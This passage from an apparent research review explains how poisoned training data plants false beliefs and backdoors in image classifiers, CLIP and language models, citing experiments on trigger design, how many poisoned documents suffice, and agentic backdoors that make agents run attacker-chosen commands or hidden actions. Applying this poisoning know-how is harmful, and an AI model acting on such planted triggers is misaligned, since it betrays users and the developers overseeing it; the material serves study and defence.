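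The difference is larger in the answers a user would see. Krestnikov had the models solve 500 test problems, always choosing the most probable next character. The largest model solved 52.8% of them after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Part of this gap arises because random errors split their probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can rank first without holding most of the total. This protects users, though it is not a preference for truth, and an attacker can remove the protection by making all the false answers agree.

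Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of the training text, names were replaced by a fixed rule, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models scored the original version higher in only 46% to 49% of comparisons, which means they had learned the false geography about as well as the true one.

### Predictable errors

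Krestnikov originally explained the advantage over random errors as an effect of compression. Lowering the cross-entropy loss amounts to finding a shorter description of the data, and one false rule has a shorter description than thousands of unrelated errors. If this explanation were right, complicated false rules should do worse than simple ones.

Two experiments failed to confirm it. In one, Krestnikov used several false rules per type of problem and picked one at random each time. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the summed share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The other experiment used a false rule for multiplication:

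a × b + T[|a| mod L]

Here T is a list of L constants. The rule adds one of them to the correct product, chosen by the remainder after dividing |a| by L. A longer list makes the rule longer to describe, but the summed share for the largest model did not grow with the list. It was 55.6% with one constant, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for correct answers depends on the length of the false rule's description, and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

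The version with one constant is an exception to the main result, and it shows that coherence alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one. The rule is perfectly coherent because it adds the same number to the first product in every problem, yet it lost to the correct answer at every model size. In the smallest model, the correct answer had a share of 62.6%. The reason may be that the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has not established this.

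A better guide is whether the model can learn which wrong answer to expect. To test this, Krestnikov kept the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem, and varied how the training data chose among them. These are the shares of the correct answer in a model with 474 million parameters:

| How the data chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
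| From all the numbers in the problem, by a formula the models never learned | 54.8% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The formula based on all the numbers is as deterministic as the others, but the models could not learn it, so it had much the same effect as choosing at random. The easiest rule to learn, based on a single digit, pushed the correct answer's share below 50%. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, with the correct answer's share at about 55% to 57% for random choices and 43% to 45% for the single-digit rule.

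When compared only with the wrong answer that the single-digit rule picks out, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability, so the score of 43.4% does not mean that the model had switched to the false answer. The model may have become less sure of the correct answer and spread more probability over the other wrong ones. Krestnikov's data are not enough to establish whether this happened, and the two datasets also contained different problems. All these models are far smaller than those in commercial use. Still, the single digit resembles a backdoor trigger, because both are easily recognised input features that determine which false answer the model should learn.

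### Learning which sources to trust

Training data come from sources of varying quality. If a network learned to discount the unreliable ones, it would have a defence that nobody had designed. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found an effect of this kind.

They fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage's data included statements that a made-up name refers to a famous person, such as that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each statement contained one of two random strings of characters, used as tags. The data also included separate examples with questions about the made-up names and their answers. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with these answers, while statements with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a statement with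 the reliable tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen".

In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new made-up names, with no questions or answers. Only the tags hinted at which statements to trust, and the model fitted both kinds equally well. When the researchers asked about the new names, the model relied more on the statements with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call such differences small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly who xyz was.

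Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes the effect of later gradient steps. A step on a statement improves the answer to a question about the same name more when steps on the statement and the question would move the weights in similar directions. After the first stage, these directions agreed more closely for statements with the reliable tag, even for names on which the model had not yet trained. This supports their explanation, though they do not regard it as conclusive.

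The same team reproduced the effect with three other pretrained language models, including Llama 2, with a small transformer trained from scratch, and with an image network that learned from grids of handwritten digits. In Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with size. All the data were artificial. Puzzlingly, on direct questions, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. Perhaps it had learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

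The effect could also help an attacker who managed to publish through a trusted source. In another experiment, the tags were a strong but imperfect guide to which statements were true, and the model made more use of false statements with the reliable tag than of true statements with the unreliable one.

A later test with a larger model found little sign of such a defence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents supporting false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Some versions of the documents cited well-known people and institutions, some cited invented ones, and some cited none. The model adopted the claims equally well from all three. It mattered much more whether the documents were consistent with the claim and supported it directly.

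This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because their first stage had taught the model exactly how reliable each tag was. Slocum and colleagues relied on what the model had learned about credibility from ordinary text, which was not enough to protect it from a coherent set of false documents.

### Signals of conflict inside a network

Even if a network learns a false fact, its activity may show that the fact conflicts with something it already knows. Clemente and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with facts the model knew, statements that contradicted known facts, and new facts about invented people. They recorded the model's activations and the gradients that a training step would use for each statement, but left the weights unchanged. They summarised both for each layer with simple statistics such as mean and quartiles, and trained standard classifiers to sort the statements into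 familiar, conflicting and novel.

The best classifier was right 94.7% of the time when the familiar facts came from GPT-2's original training, and 99.5% of the time when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on them. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The information needed to detect a conflict is therefore available during training. Standard training computes the same kind of gradients at every step but uses them only to make the new answer more probable.

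However, a true fact would also count as a conflict if it corrected something false that the model had learned. Clemente and colleagues found that the model's output probabilities alone worked well, so the signal may reflect little more than the low probability the model assigns to the answer. The novel facts may have been especially easy to recognise because they involved invented names such as Sylvan Myrthil. A new fact about a well-known person would be a harder test.

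Clemente and colleagues found some resistance to conflicting facts: when they trained all the weights, the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn them as to learn novel facts. But the models did learn them, and lost other knowledge in the process. In the main experiment, GPT-2 first learned 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more, and then 1,000 statements that contradicted the second group. Accuracy on the original 2,000 facts stayed at about 93% after the novel facts, but dropped sharply after the contradictions, which were unrelated to them. The researchers report accuracies below 60% even with only 10 to 100 conflicting facts.

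Restricting the updates to neurons the model had used little before did not prevent the damage. The loss of unrelated facts might alert a developer who tests for it, but it does not keep the false ones out. An attacker who only wants to degrade the model could exploit this loss.

The classification results come only from GPT-2, and the damage experiments used two sizes of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, all of which are small, old models. The updates contained only new statements, whereas ordinary training mixes contradictions with plenty of other text that can keep reinforcing old knowledge.

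### Implanted facts in larger models

Slocum and colleagues used a more realistic procedure. For each false claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible reports of recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

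The researchers tested how deeply the model believed a claim by examining its behaviour and internal representations. A model that believed the claim about cakes would use 450°F when writing software for an oven, and would keep to that temperature when challenged. By these measures, the model came to believe most of the claims. Its belief fell only slightly when the researchers told it that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. For most kinds of claim, it also kept its belief through a four-round debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Giving a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, more time to think made little difference.

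For comparison, Slocum and colleagues tried a method that edits individual associations in the model's weights. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest, and the result did not hold up. Training on coherent documents worked better, and the more varied the documents were, the more the model used the claim in related tasks. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents and increased further with more. There was also some evidence that training on documents works better in larger models, so scale alone may not bring more resistance.

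Existing knowledge offered some protection against the most implausible claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. On most measures, the probability the model assigned to a claim before training explained about 60% of the variation in how well the implant worked.

A model may be harder to mislead about a fact if it also knows related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Illusions of Confidence?*, using misleading text in the prompt instead of the training data. They selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading text cut its accuracy on them from 100% to 33.8%, so a model that answers consistently can still be misled. In a separate test, the model first saw misleading answers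 presented as coming from other AI agents. Its accuracy fell by 17.6 points on facts whose related facts it knew well, and by 28.8 points on more isolated facts. This difference has yet to be tested with conflicting training data.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for traces of the false claims inside the model using probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes to tell true claims from false ones, and tested them on topics not seen in training. These probes identified most of the false claims, perhaps partly because of quirks in the synthetic documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

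So the model could adopt a false claim even though its activations still distinguished that claim from true ones. The probes missed most of the most plausible false claims, which contradicted little or nothing the model had learned. They missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

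## How poisoned examples use learned features

According to premise 4, poisoned examples need not contradict the rest of the training data. Backdoors are the clearest case. If no clean photograph has a yellow square in the corner, a network can learn the exception described earlier, classifying any image with the square as an aeroplane, and still fit every clean example.

It is much harder to make a network misclassify ordinary frogs, because every clean frog photograph trains it to answer "frog". The poisoned examples have to outnumber the clean ones, as in the earlier example where an attacker needed 91 false labels to overturn 90 correct ones. Krestnikov's language models likewise preferred a coherent false rule only when it was more common than the correct one. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker chooses inputs that have no clean labels.

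Several results fit this interpretation of why backdoors need so little poisoned data, but nobody has established it for deep networks in general.

### Triggers that clean data do not oppose

Let ρ be the poison fraction. For an input x, let p(x) be how common similar inputs are among the clean examples, and q(x) how common they are among the poisoned ones. If all the clean examples near x have the label "frog" and all the poisoned ones have the label "aeroplane", the share of "aeroplane" labels near x is

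ρq(x) / ((1 − ρ)p(x) + ρq(x))

Suppose 0.1% of the training examples are poisoned. If inputs like x are equally common among clean and poisoned examples, 0.1% of the labels on those inputs come from poisoned examples. If they are 10,000 times as common among the poisoned examples, 91% do. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) derives the same dependence on the ratio of q to p for an ideal classifier. It concludes that triggered examples dominate most easily where clean data are sparse, and adding a trigger moves an input into such a region.

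Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied the extreme case, in which clean data never enter the region at all. The simplest version has a linear classifier, which chooses between two classes by the sign of a score w·x. Suppose the clean inputs do not vary in some direction v, so that v·x = 0 for all of them. One pixel might be black in every clean image, for example. Take weights w that classify the clean data correctly and ignore v, and add a multiple of v to them. The score of a clean input stays the same:

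(w + cv)·x = w·x

The attacker's trigger adds v to the input, which changes the score to

(w + cv)·(x + v) = w·x + c|v|²

A large enough c therefore gives every triggered input the attacker's label without changing any prediction on clean data. The clean examples provide no gradient that would reduce c.

Manoj and Blum proved that a learner that minimises its training errors will probably acquire such a backdoor once there are enough poisoned examples. The number required depends on how complex the learner's rules can be and on the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poison can be a tiny fraction of a large dataset. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction is mostly unused when inputs have far more dimensions than the clean data occupy.

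They also define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate groups of inputs, outside the clean data, that a learner could label in every possible combination while still labelling all the clean data correctly. If this capacity is zero, no backdoor of this kind is possible. The ability of large networks to fit exceptions, described in premise 2, therefore also allows poison to be consistent with the rest of the data.

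*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large a trigger must be when clean data vary at least a little in every direction, as real data usually do. For normally distributed data, the best trigger of a given size points in the direction in which clean data vary least. Its squared length must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction works. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why invisible triggers succeed, since natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

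Their simulation with two-dimensional data agrees with the theory, but the direction of least variation was also at right angles to the difference between the two classes, so either property could have caused the result. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the training data poisoned, and varied the direction of the trigger. The attack worked best in directions where the clean images varied little. They proved the same result for linear classifiers trained with a squared loss, and attribute it to those directions lacking signal that could counteract the trigger.

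Flynn and colleagues also found that making the trigger stronger in the training data can weaken the attack. The trigger shown to the trained model may have a fixed strength, for example if it is a sticker of a set size on a road sign. If the training trigger has strength α and the model gives its direction a weight k, the trigger adds αk to a poisoned example's score. The loss on the poisoned examples is close to zero once αk is large enough, so a stronger training trigger needs a smaller weight. A weaker trigger shown later is multiplied by that small weight and has little effect. Attack success therefore peaks at a moderate training strength and then declines, both in their theory and in ResNet-18. Accuracy on clean data rises with the training strength, because poisoned examples that are easier to fit disturb the rest of the model less.

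These results do not prove the interpretation. A trigger might be easy to learn even if some clean examples contradicted it, because it is the same in every poisoned example and stands out more clearly in a direction with little natural variation. A more direct test would add correctly labelled frogs with yellow squares to the training data and measure how many are needed to cancel the backdoor.

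Poison is also consistent with the clean data only if the learner can make an exception for the trigger. Manoj and Blum give a case in which it can't. Suppose the clean data leave a gap on each side of a linear boundary, and the trigger moves inputs by no more than the width of that gap. A classifier that has to keep the full gap cannot fit both the clean data and enough poisoned examples, so the developer can tell from the poor fit that something is wrong. But the developer has to know how wide the gap should be, and standard training of deep networks does not require a gap of any set width. For those networks, premise 4 is well supported.

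### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues developed a clean-label attack that can change the network's answer for an unmodified input, whereas a backdoor attacker has to add the trigger to later inputs. Their method, called feature collision, puts two different images at nearly the same point in the network's feature space.

The attacker chooses a target t, such as a particular photograph of an aeroplane, and a base image b from another class, such as a frog. The poison is the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

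‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the learned representation of x. The first term is small if the image's representation is close to the aeroplane's. The second is small if the image's pixels are close to the frog's, so that a person will label it "frog". β sets the balance between the two. Both terms can be small at once because pixel changes that people hardly notice can greatly change a network's features, as adversarial examples also show. The attacker needs to know the network's weights but not its training data. Knowing the weights is realistic when many developers download the same feature extractor.

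A person sees no contradiction between the poisoned frog image and its label, but the label contradicts the trained model's prediction. The loss on this example is therefore high, and training changes the model to reduce it.

What changes depends on which layers the developer trains. In the simplest case, the developer keeps the feature extractor fixed and trains only the final layer. Let w be the difference between the weight vectors for "frog" and "aeroplane". The scores of the poison p and the target t can then differ only slightly:

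|w·f(p) − w·f(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

If the two representations are close enough, a final layer that confidently classifies the poison as a frog must also classify the target as a frog. The target is not in the training set, so training does not penalize this error.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish, built on a frozen Inception V3 network. They ran 1,099 experiments, each with a different target and a single poisoned image among about 1,800 training images. Every attack succeeded, and the model gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on other test images fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The poisoned image rotated the boundary between the classes by an average of 23 degrees. Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task with an attack based on influence functions.

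Perfect success is not typical of such classifiers. This final layer had more weights than training examples, which guaranteed that it could fit the poison.

A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained every layer of their small CIFAR-10 network. The final layer's decision boundary hardly moved, but the early layers changed so that the network again represented the poisoned frog as a frog, while the target aeroplane stayed among the other aeroplanes. The poison had exploited a flaw in the features, and training on it with its correct label repaired the flaw. Feature learning can therefore protect a network, although nothing in training identified the image as poison.

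About 50 poisoned images overcame this protection. The researchers made them from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each one. To separate the target from the poison, the network would have needed features that distinguish it from all 50 varied images. This network often failed to learn such features, and the target moved into the base class along with the poison. With 50 images, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. In a separate experiment, the researchers made the network classify 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes as frogs, and 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified least confidently. This difference fits the explanation given above for backdoors, because unusual targets have fewer clean examples nearby to keep them in their class.

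These attacks retrained an existing network for only ten passes through the data. Images made to collide with the target in one set of features may no longer collide after longer training. *Witches' Brew* (2020), by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, instead used gradient matching, which alters images so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the false label. The images then do not have to resemble the target in feature space. The attack worked on networks trained from scratch, including on ImageNet.

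### Frozen and learned features

The ability to learn new features made a single poisoned image harmless in the collision experiments, but it can also help the attacker. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger has to be as the poison becomes rarer, both for a model with frozen features and for one that learns its features.

Their data consist of three clusters, each with the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread around its centre:

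| Cluster | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source class | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean target class | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned examples | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

The attacker takes some examples of the source class, moves them a distance α in the trigger direction v, and labels them as the target class. In this model, π is the poisoned share of the source class, so π/2 of the whole dataset is poisoned.

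The classifier is a single quadratic neuron, which chooses a class by the sign of

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The product u·x is the neuron's feature. Squaring it lets the neuron respond strongly to inputs far out in the direction u. Training sets w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label.

Seddik and Seddik model frozen features by setting β to zero, which leaves a linear classifier. They do this because a feature direction chosen at random before training is almost perpendicular to any particular trigger when the data have many dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, the typical overlap is about 1/55 of the maximum. They model learned features by pointing u along the trigger, adjusted for the spread of the data.

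The trigger strength α an attacker needs follows from how the trigger's effect on the score grows. We assume that the trigger direction v is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and measure α in units of the clean data's spread along v.

With frozen features, the poison shifts the weights w along v by an amount proportional to πα, the share of poisoned examples times their distance from the others. A triggered test input lies a distance α along v, so its score changes in proportion to πα². To keep the same success rate as π falls, the attacker must keep πα² constant, so the required strength α grows as π^(−1/2).

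With learned features, the squared feature of a triggered input is about α². Training gives that squared feature a weight β proportional to πα², again because of the share and position of the poisoned examples. The squared feature therefore adds an amount proportional to πα² × α² = πα⁴ to the score, so as the poisoned share π shrinks, the required strength α grows only as π^(−1/4).

If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be 100^(1/2) = 10 times stronger with frozen features, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. The paper's formulas for small π also give absolute values. The table shows the strengths needed for a 90% attack success rate when the model is about 93% accurate on clean data:

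| Poisoned share of the source class (π) | Frozen features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Without poison, β is exactly zero, because the squared feature does not help separate the clean classes. The feature becomes useful to the neuron only when poison is added. This supports premise 5, that a network learns its features from the same data that contains the poison. The highest possible success rate is the same in both cases, about 98.5% in this example, because the spread of the data always leaves a few triggered inputs on the correct side of the boundary.

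The poison changes overall clean accuracy only by an amount proportional to π², which is far smaller than π when π is small. The changes proportional to π cancel because the model loses as much accuracy on the source class as it gains on the target class. A developer who measured the two classes separately could in principle see the difference, but in this example it is only about 0.3 percentage points for each class when π is 1%.

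Seddik and Seddik checked the exponents using pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 (ships and birds). The required trigger strengths followed slopes close to −1/2 and −1/4. However, the researchers trained the neuron on random samples from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, so the experiment tests whether the formulas hold with limited data more than whether they describe real photographs. The values of π ranged from 1% to 36%, which is a lot of poison for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

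They also compared attack success rates at fixed trigger strengths. With a poison fraction π of 1% and a trigger strength α of 3, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97% with learned features and 28% with frozen ones. On MNIST the rates were 99% and 28%. Poisoning did not change accuracy on clean data. However, clean accuracy on MNIST was 97% with learned features and only 85% with frozen ones, although the theory predicts that they should be equal. Something besides the predicted mechanism must therefore have contributed to the difference between those models. In another experiment, they trained a full network on each dataset, once with nearly frozen features and once with features free to change. At every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough to attack the network that learned its features. This supports the claim that feature learning makes less artificial models easier to attack too.

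The theory idealises feature learning by pointing u along the trigger from the start. In one example where training chose u instead, its overlap with the trigger direction was 95% of the maximum for a moderate trigger and 64% for a very strong one. Partial overlap is enough, since when π is 0.01%, the squared feature becomes more important than the linear weights at an overlap of only about 10%. The theory's other simplifications, which are harder to assess, are that it covers one neuron, two classes and unlimited training data. It also assumes that the trigger is as strong at test time as in training, so it doesn't reproduce the finding by Flynn and colleagues that a stronger trigger can backfire.

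The paper describes triggers as easier for the attacker in directions where clean data vary a lot, but by its formula they are easier where clean data vary little. The formula agrees with Wang and colleagues and with Flynn and colleagues. The tests with image data used the direction of greatest variation, which by the formula is the hardest for the attacker.

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a possible reason why the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model hardly grows with its training set. It can be only part of the reason, because if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grow, π falls and the required trigger strength still rises, though slowly.

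### Poisoning a shared representation

Feature collision exploits a feature extractor that was trained on clean data. An attacker who instead poisons the extractor's training data can affect many systems at once, because developers reuse the same pretrained network for different tasks.

Models that connect images with text are a natural target for poisoning because developers train them on millions of captioned pictures from the web that nobody has checked. CLIP, a well-known example, has one network that turns an image a into a vector f(a) and another that turns a caption b into a vector g(b) in the same space. Training increases the similarity between f(a) and g(b) when the image and caption belong together, and reduces it when they do not. This method, called contrastive learning, needs no class labels.

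Developers can use the result as a classifier in two ways. In zero-shot classification, they compare an image's vector with the vectors of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and choose the closest description. Alternatively, they use their own labelled data to train a linear probe on image vectors.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned CLIP models by adding images to the training data with captions that described something else. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the model, used as a zero-shot classifier with 1,000 classes, assigned a chosen image to the attacker's class in 40% of attempts. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million, the attack succeeded in 20% of attempts. They also planted backdoors triggered by a patch that covered less than 1% of the image. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, about half of these backdoor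 attacks on zero-shot classifiers succeeded.

Web captions often have little to do with their pictures, so a mismatched caption is not unusual. The model can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving either the image's vector or the caption's. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions for the attacker's class so that the model would move the image's vector, since changing the vectors of all those captions is harder than changing that of one image. The clean data probably add to this difference, because many ordinary pictures of basketballs keep the vectors of "basketball" captions from moving far, while few or no other examples constrain the vector of the attacker's image.

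The backdoor made the model produce similar vectors for images containing the trigger, whatever the images showed. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, unrelated clean images typically had a similarity of about 0.1. Adding the trigger raised the average to 0.78. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes such attacks as changing the geometry of the representation, and not only the boundaries between classes. A new classifier built on the model receives very similar vectors for all triggered images, so it will tend to give them the same answer, even if its developer trains it only on clean, correctly labeled data.

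Carlini and Terzis tested how well the attacks carried over to linear probes trained on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures. When they poisoned the model to misclassify one image, the probe was vulnerable whenever the zero-shot classifier was. Backdoors carried over less reliably, and some worked in zero-shot classification but not with a probe. The researchers do not explain this, but the poison may move triggered images towards the vectors of certain captions, which a zero-shot classifier uses directly and a probe does not. A developer who builds on a poisoned model therefore inherits its distorted representation, but not necessarily the specific wrong answer that the attacker intended.

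Larger models were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, worked in some training runs with 5 million, and worked consistently with about 30 million. This fits Manoj and Blum's theory that a learner needs spare capacity to acquire a backdoor. These models are small by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* reports that researchers later extended the attack to networks that learn from graphs and to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The weakness is therefore not specific to pictures and captions. The paper argues that defences have to examine the representation itself, since contrastive training has no class labels to check.

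## How much poisoned data an attack needs

Earlier research on poisoning language models mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make large models safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place. But if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset doesn't protect the model, and it gives attackers more places to put their text. Experiments suggest that the number matters most for simple backdoors, while the fraction matters most for general damage to a model. For more complicated aims, researchers have not yet found a reliable threshold for either the number or the fraction.

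### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and trained three models with each number of poisoned documents.

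Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

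With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. The result changed little even though the fraction was 22 times smaller for the larger model. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

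Clean data may still have some effect. The larger models were trained on more clean data, but larger models also learn more from each example, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data keep the model size fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range. A weak dilution effect would also fit the quadratic-neuron theory, in which a 22-fold fall in the poison fraction raises the required trigger strength only about 2.2-fold.

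Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through and varied the poison fraction between 0.1% and 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the attack needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that dense batches use up the poison in fewer steps.

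In fine-tuning, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger follows them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at all three dataset sizes tested. They fitted this formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the size of the dataset and M the poison count:

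success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^M)

According to the formula, 90% success takes 39 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 44 in a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the experiments suggest, so the formula is more useful for showing how slowly the requirement grows. The learning rate mattered more than dataset size. Raising it by a factor of 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

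Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The language-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly. In one test it faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took much longer than the one before. In Llama, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples after the poisoned ones reduced the success rate almost to zero. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. However, a developer must first guess which behaviour to correct.

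The behaviours in these experiments are simple, and the largest of the 72 models is far smaller than today's leading ones. The 72 models also had no post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive. They left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and two studies from 2026 suggest that they do.

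### Backdoors that make an agent act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice whenever the trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the large collection of web text on which a model first trains. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training, which the backdoor had to survive.

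The attack worked with 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens poisoned, and its success rate rose with model size. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produced the command. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the success rate was 13.1% with 600 million parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. When the trigger was a string of rare symbols, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The two triggers came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. In single attempts, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file-path trigger.

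Much smaller amounts of poison had little effect in most runs. These are results with the rare-symbol trigger, each from a single training run:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison fraction | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
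| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes. These documents were around 200 tokens each, compared with an average of 1,680 in the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues. Their 250 documents therefore contained about as many tokens as 2,000 of the file-path documents, an amount that had almost no effect here.

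Neither the count nor the fraction of poisoned documents predicts the results well. The same 50,000 documents produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models, and the attack succeeded most often in the middle-sized model, although its poison fraction was lower than the smallest model's. Chance could explain much of this variation, since success rates in three otherwise identical runs of the largest model at a poison fraction of 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Success also depended on the content of the poison. Documents that stated the association between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. With the file-path trigger, the success rates in the largest model were 92.7% for the prose documents and 3.2% for the conversations.

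The number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). *SilentCall* used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made an agent perform an additional hidden action when the date in its instructions fell in a certain year. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much narrower test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' test.

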